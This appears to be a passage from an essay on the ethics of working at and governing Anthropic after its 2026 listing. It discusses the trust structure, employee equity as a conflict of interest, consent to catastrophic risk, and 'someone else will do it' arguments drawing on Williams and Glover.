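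Outside investors therefore have almost no power to punish a pause by replacing the managers. A Los Angeles Times columnist complained in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders have "zero voice" and must trust the founders. Their lack of power is arguably an advantage for safety, since the people who bought shares in November mostly want the price to rise.

The structure offers less protection against insiders. NPR reports that all seven founders, together with a majority of shareholder votes, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months, the founders and employees could combine to neutralise the trustees. Mowshowitz also thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it well suited to ensuring good governance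 in general but not to judging AI safety. The founders and employees know the most about the models, which is a reason to give them the power, but they also have the most money at stake.

### Equity as a conflict of interest

Few people who make decisions about public safety have as much of their own money involved as Anthropic's employees. NPR estimates that the company's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity. That is an average of $44 million each, or at most $17 million for the rest if the total includes the founders, who each have more than $20 billion, though holdings differ widely between early and recent staff. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 10 percent, the average employee would lose $4.4 million, or up to $1.7 million by the lower figure.

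When Carlsmith announced that he was joining the company, one reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, since his work might some day lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said it could bias how a person reads the evidence, and could tempt even someone who reads it correctly to act in their own financial interest, which may not be what is best for the world.

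Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for the time being and keep the question open. His reasons included what he might donate, the freedom to fund his own projects, and his family, and he said openly that some of these were not altruistic. He also worried that asking only safety researchers to give up equity would leave them earning much less than their colleagues in capabilities, which would give people who care about both safety and money a reason to choose the capabilities team. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this, though an employee can be afraid of losing a salary too.

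Another participant thought equity might even help inside the company, because someone who argues for a costly delay is more persuasive to colleagues if they would lose money too. Outside the company, equity makes that person less persuasive, because many people already suspect that AI firms talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

#### Giving the money away

Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, and many employees have made pledges of their own. One legally committed half of his shares to charity. This reduces the conflict less than one might expect, partly because of how Anthropic matches donations. Relatively early employees get three dollars from the company for each dollar of equity they pledge, up to half of their holding. Take an employee with $10 million in shares who pledges half. Charities will receive

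$5 million + 3 × $5 million = $20 million

and the employee keeps $5 million. If the share price falls by 10 percent, and the match falls with it, the employee loses $500,000 instead of $1 million, but the charities lose $2 million. A selfish employee now has less reason to worry about the price. A generous one may have more, and may find it easier to excuse, because the money would have saved lives. The founders' pledge is voluntary, and even if they keep it, each will still have over $4 billion.

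Selling shares is a simpler remedy. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. The founders together sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion, a small part of what the founders own.

#### Two resignations

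Equity can also affect what former employees say in public. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company's exit documents required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity was worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he had not known about the provision. According to the late-2025 critique, Anthropic's severance agreements contained similar clauses, which the company dropped only after the criticism of OpenAI.

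If employees who leave because they are worried about AI risk have to stay silent to keep their money, the public hears about that risk mainly from those who stayed.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, two months before Anthropic went public and made many of his colleagues rich. On the day the shares began trading, he spoke outside the company's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

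Giving up a large sum is good evidence that someone means what they say, but it doesn't show that they are right, since sincere people can be wrong in either direction. It is also weak evidence of how many employees would do the same. Some who share Coxon's fears may have stayed because they have children or debts, or because they think they can do more good from inside. When the most worried people leave, those who remain to vote on the company's future are less worried on average.

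Some bias would remain even without the money. Haggstrom thinks Amodei is probably driven more by glory and ambition than by commercial incentives. He objects in particular to Amodei's claim that people who do not build AI systems every day are badly calibrated about how those systems will behave. Amodei may be right that practical experience teaches researchers to distrust neat theories. But almost everyone with that experience works, or used to work, for a company that sells AI, so the people best placed to judge the danger also have the most to gain from finding it small. Haggstrom thinks insiders should publish their reasons in enough detail for others to check them.

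### People who did not consent

Securities law requires Anthropic to warn people about risks before they buy its shares. Someone alarmed by the 93 pages of risks in the prospectus can decide not to invest, but they can't opt out of the risk from AI itself, and neither can the billions of people who will never see the prospectus. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

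People often impose small risks on one another without asking. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians, for example, and most people accept this because the risk is tiny and they benefit from other people's driving. The objection from consent therefore depends on how large the risk is, but it doesn't need a high estimate. With a world population of 8 billion, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone is an expected 80 million deaths. No government would license a factory that carried that risk, even if its owners promised cheaper medicine. Two people who put the risk from AI at 1 percent and 20 percent may well disagree about whether a delay is worthwhile, and still agree that no company should decide on its own to take either risk.

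Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion can treat developing AI like driving, which endangers other people slightly but doesn't require their permission. It is hard to say where between one in a billion and 1 percent permission becomes necessary, especially when the estimate is disputed. A developer who chooses the estimate also chooses whether anyone else has a say, which is a good reason to leave it to someone with no stake in the answer.

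#### The people whom delay would harm

Defenders of speed reply that nobody consented to delay either. A person with cancer in 2026, for example, might have lived if AI had arrived two years sooner. Bostrom answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, only more slowly. Amodei spoke at the listing about his father, who died of a disease that later became curable.

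This is a serious reply, and it shows that unanimous consent is an impossible standard. If everyone can veto both building superintelligence and delaying it, no course of action is permissible. The reply supports a fair way of deciding, such as the majority consent Haggstrom proposes, in which the sick can vote for speed and others can vote for caution, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for both groups.

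The two harms may also differ in kind. An engineer who helps build a machine that kills a stranger has at least contributed to the death, while one who declines to build a machine that might have cured the stranger has not killed the stranger. Most people think this difference matters, although consequentialists, who judge actions by their results alone, do not. It is a better defense for an engineer who refuses the job than for a government that bans the work, because the government actively stops other people from developing a cure, and patients could fairly ask it to justify that.

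The strength of the reply depends on the risk estimate, how fast safety research would reduce the risk during the wait, and how much weight the benefits deserve. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose whether to develop AI that could do all economically valuable work. In the model, the planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction even when it is unlikely, and might prefer not to build the AI if the risk could not fall to zero.

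That result reverses only if a year of life can keep getting better without limit, so that a rich enough future can outweigh the danger. Even then, the planner would spend heavily to make AI safer. If Growiec and Prettner are right, a company that wants to justify building AI by its benefits needs a large safety budget too. But their planner, like Bostrom's, decides on everybody's behalf, so the model can't establish who has the right to take a risk, even when it shows that the risk is worth taking.

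### "If I don't, someone else will"

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that resembles the choice many engineers face. George, a chemist, can't find work, and his family is suffering for it. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but his colleague points out that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly.

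If George accepts, his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later, but Williams thought these results did not make the choice easy. A person has a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as distinct from what others will do if they refuse, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments that make up his life. If he must give it up whenever someone worse would take the job, how he lives will depend on what other people plan to do.

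Williams's point applies to anyone who believes the work is wrong, whether they put p(doom) at 5 percent or 50, but not to someone like Barnett, who thinks faster AI will do good. The consequentialist answer also holds if the estimate changes, because a more dangerous technology makes it more important to keep the eager rival out.

#### When a replacement is really a replacement

Few engineers are in George's position, because taking a job from an eager rival helps only if the rival then does something less harmful. Suppose an engineer would do one unit of capabilities work a year and the next candidate would do 0.9. Her decision adds 0.1 units to the world's total if the candidate she displaces leaves the field, but the full unit if that candidate joins another AI company. When companies are hiring everyone they can find, the candidate is more likely to join another company, so the claim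 that "someone else will do it if I don't" is mostly false. George would also have to work slowly on purpose to delay the weapons, which an employer would notice.

Jonathan Glover examined arguments of this kind in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a village where 100 people are each about to eat a lunch of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have qualms, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a person's share of a harm counts even if it is too small for anyone to perceive.

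A similar sum works for small probabilities. Take Expert 8's estimate that an average researcher brings AGI forward by an hour and a half for each year of work. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, and safety research is reducing that by 1 percentage point a year. Losing an hour and a half of it raises the risk by

0.01 × 1.5/8,760 ≈ 0.0000017

which, across 8 billion people, is about 14,000 expected deaths. Nobody will ever be able to trace them to the researcher. But an earlier launch would also save some of the people who die each day, and that benefit is about

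0.80 × 170,000 × 1.5/24 ≈ 8,500 lives

On these assumptions the harm is larger. If safety research reduced the risk by only 0.3 points a year, the expected deaths would fall to about 4,100 and the benefit would be larger. The smallness of one person's share doesn't excuse the work, and it doesn't condemn it either, since it shrinks the good and the harm by the same proportion. (The sum leaves out future generations, who would make the harm much greater.)

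Glover's bandit example rebuts the claim that "my share is too small to matter", but it doesn't cover cases where someone else would really take your place. In those cases, he asked people to look for effects they had overlooked, such as the example a refusal sets. He was less sympathetic to the idea, from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that what matters is that the evil does not come into the world through me. If refusing to take part leaves other people worse off, the person who refuses needs a better reason than that, and Williams would say that George has one.

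#### Companies as replacements

Kaplan defends the February policy by arguing that if Anthropic pauses, a less careful company will take the lead. This is the older chemist's argument on a larger scale, and it is partly convincing. Other companies would soon use the data centres Anthropic has reserved, and its customers could switch to a rival within days. Its researchers are less certain to move to a rival, and some might leave capabilities work altogether.

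The overlooked effects are also much larger for a company than for an employee. Hardly anyone would notice if George turned down a job. If a company worth over a trillion dollars stopped training and published its reasons, governments and the staff of every competitor would notice, and many of those staff have already asked for a way to slow down. Holden Karnofsky gave a similar answer when asked what he would do if he ran an AI company and did not know whether its model was dangerous. He thought the main question was whether a pause would bring regulation and persuade other companies to stop, or whether people would laugh and carry on.

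Nobody knows which, but each company that doesn't stop to find out gives the others a reason to continue, since they can truthfully say that their rivals haven't stopped. At a conference after the listing, Altman called the competition between developers "a race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad.

### Complicity

Replaceability also doesn't remove every kind of guilt, because a person can be complicit without changing the outcome. A getaway driver is an accomplice because he knowingly helped with a robbery, even if the robbers had a second driver waiting.

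The comparison holds only if the company's project is wrong, which depends on the risk estimate and the argument from consent. An AI company is an ordinary employer to someone who thinks the danger is negligible, but for someone who thinks it is taking an unjustifiable risk with everyone's lives, it matters how directly an employee contributes to that risk. An engineer who makes training faster resembles the driver. A researcher who tests the models for deception is more like a doctor who treats the robbers' hostages, although her work may also make the company look more responsible than it is. Carlsmith relies on a distinction like this when he says he could rightly work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good.

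Two people disagreed online about the duties of Anthropic's employees. One argued that anyone who gives years of work to a powerful organisation has a strong duty to find out whether it is doing serious harm, and to object if its leaders oppose useful regulation. The other thought the right amount of caution was hard to judge, and denied that people had any simple obligation to stay away from the company. He added that safety-minded people often have strong and rather arbitrary opinions, so it had sometimes been good that Anthropic's leaders faced little pressure from their staff.

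The duty to find out is the easier one to defend because employees don't have to settle on a risk estimate first. An employee who puts the risk at 2 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent can both ask what evidence would make their company stop and who would have the power to stop it. They can also check whether the answer has changed since they joined, as it did at Anthropic between 2023 and 2026.
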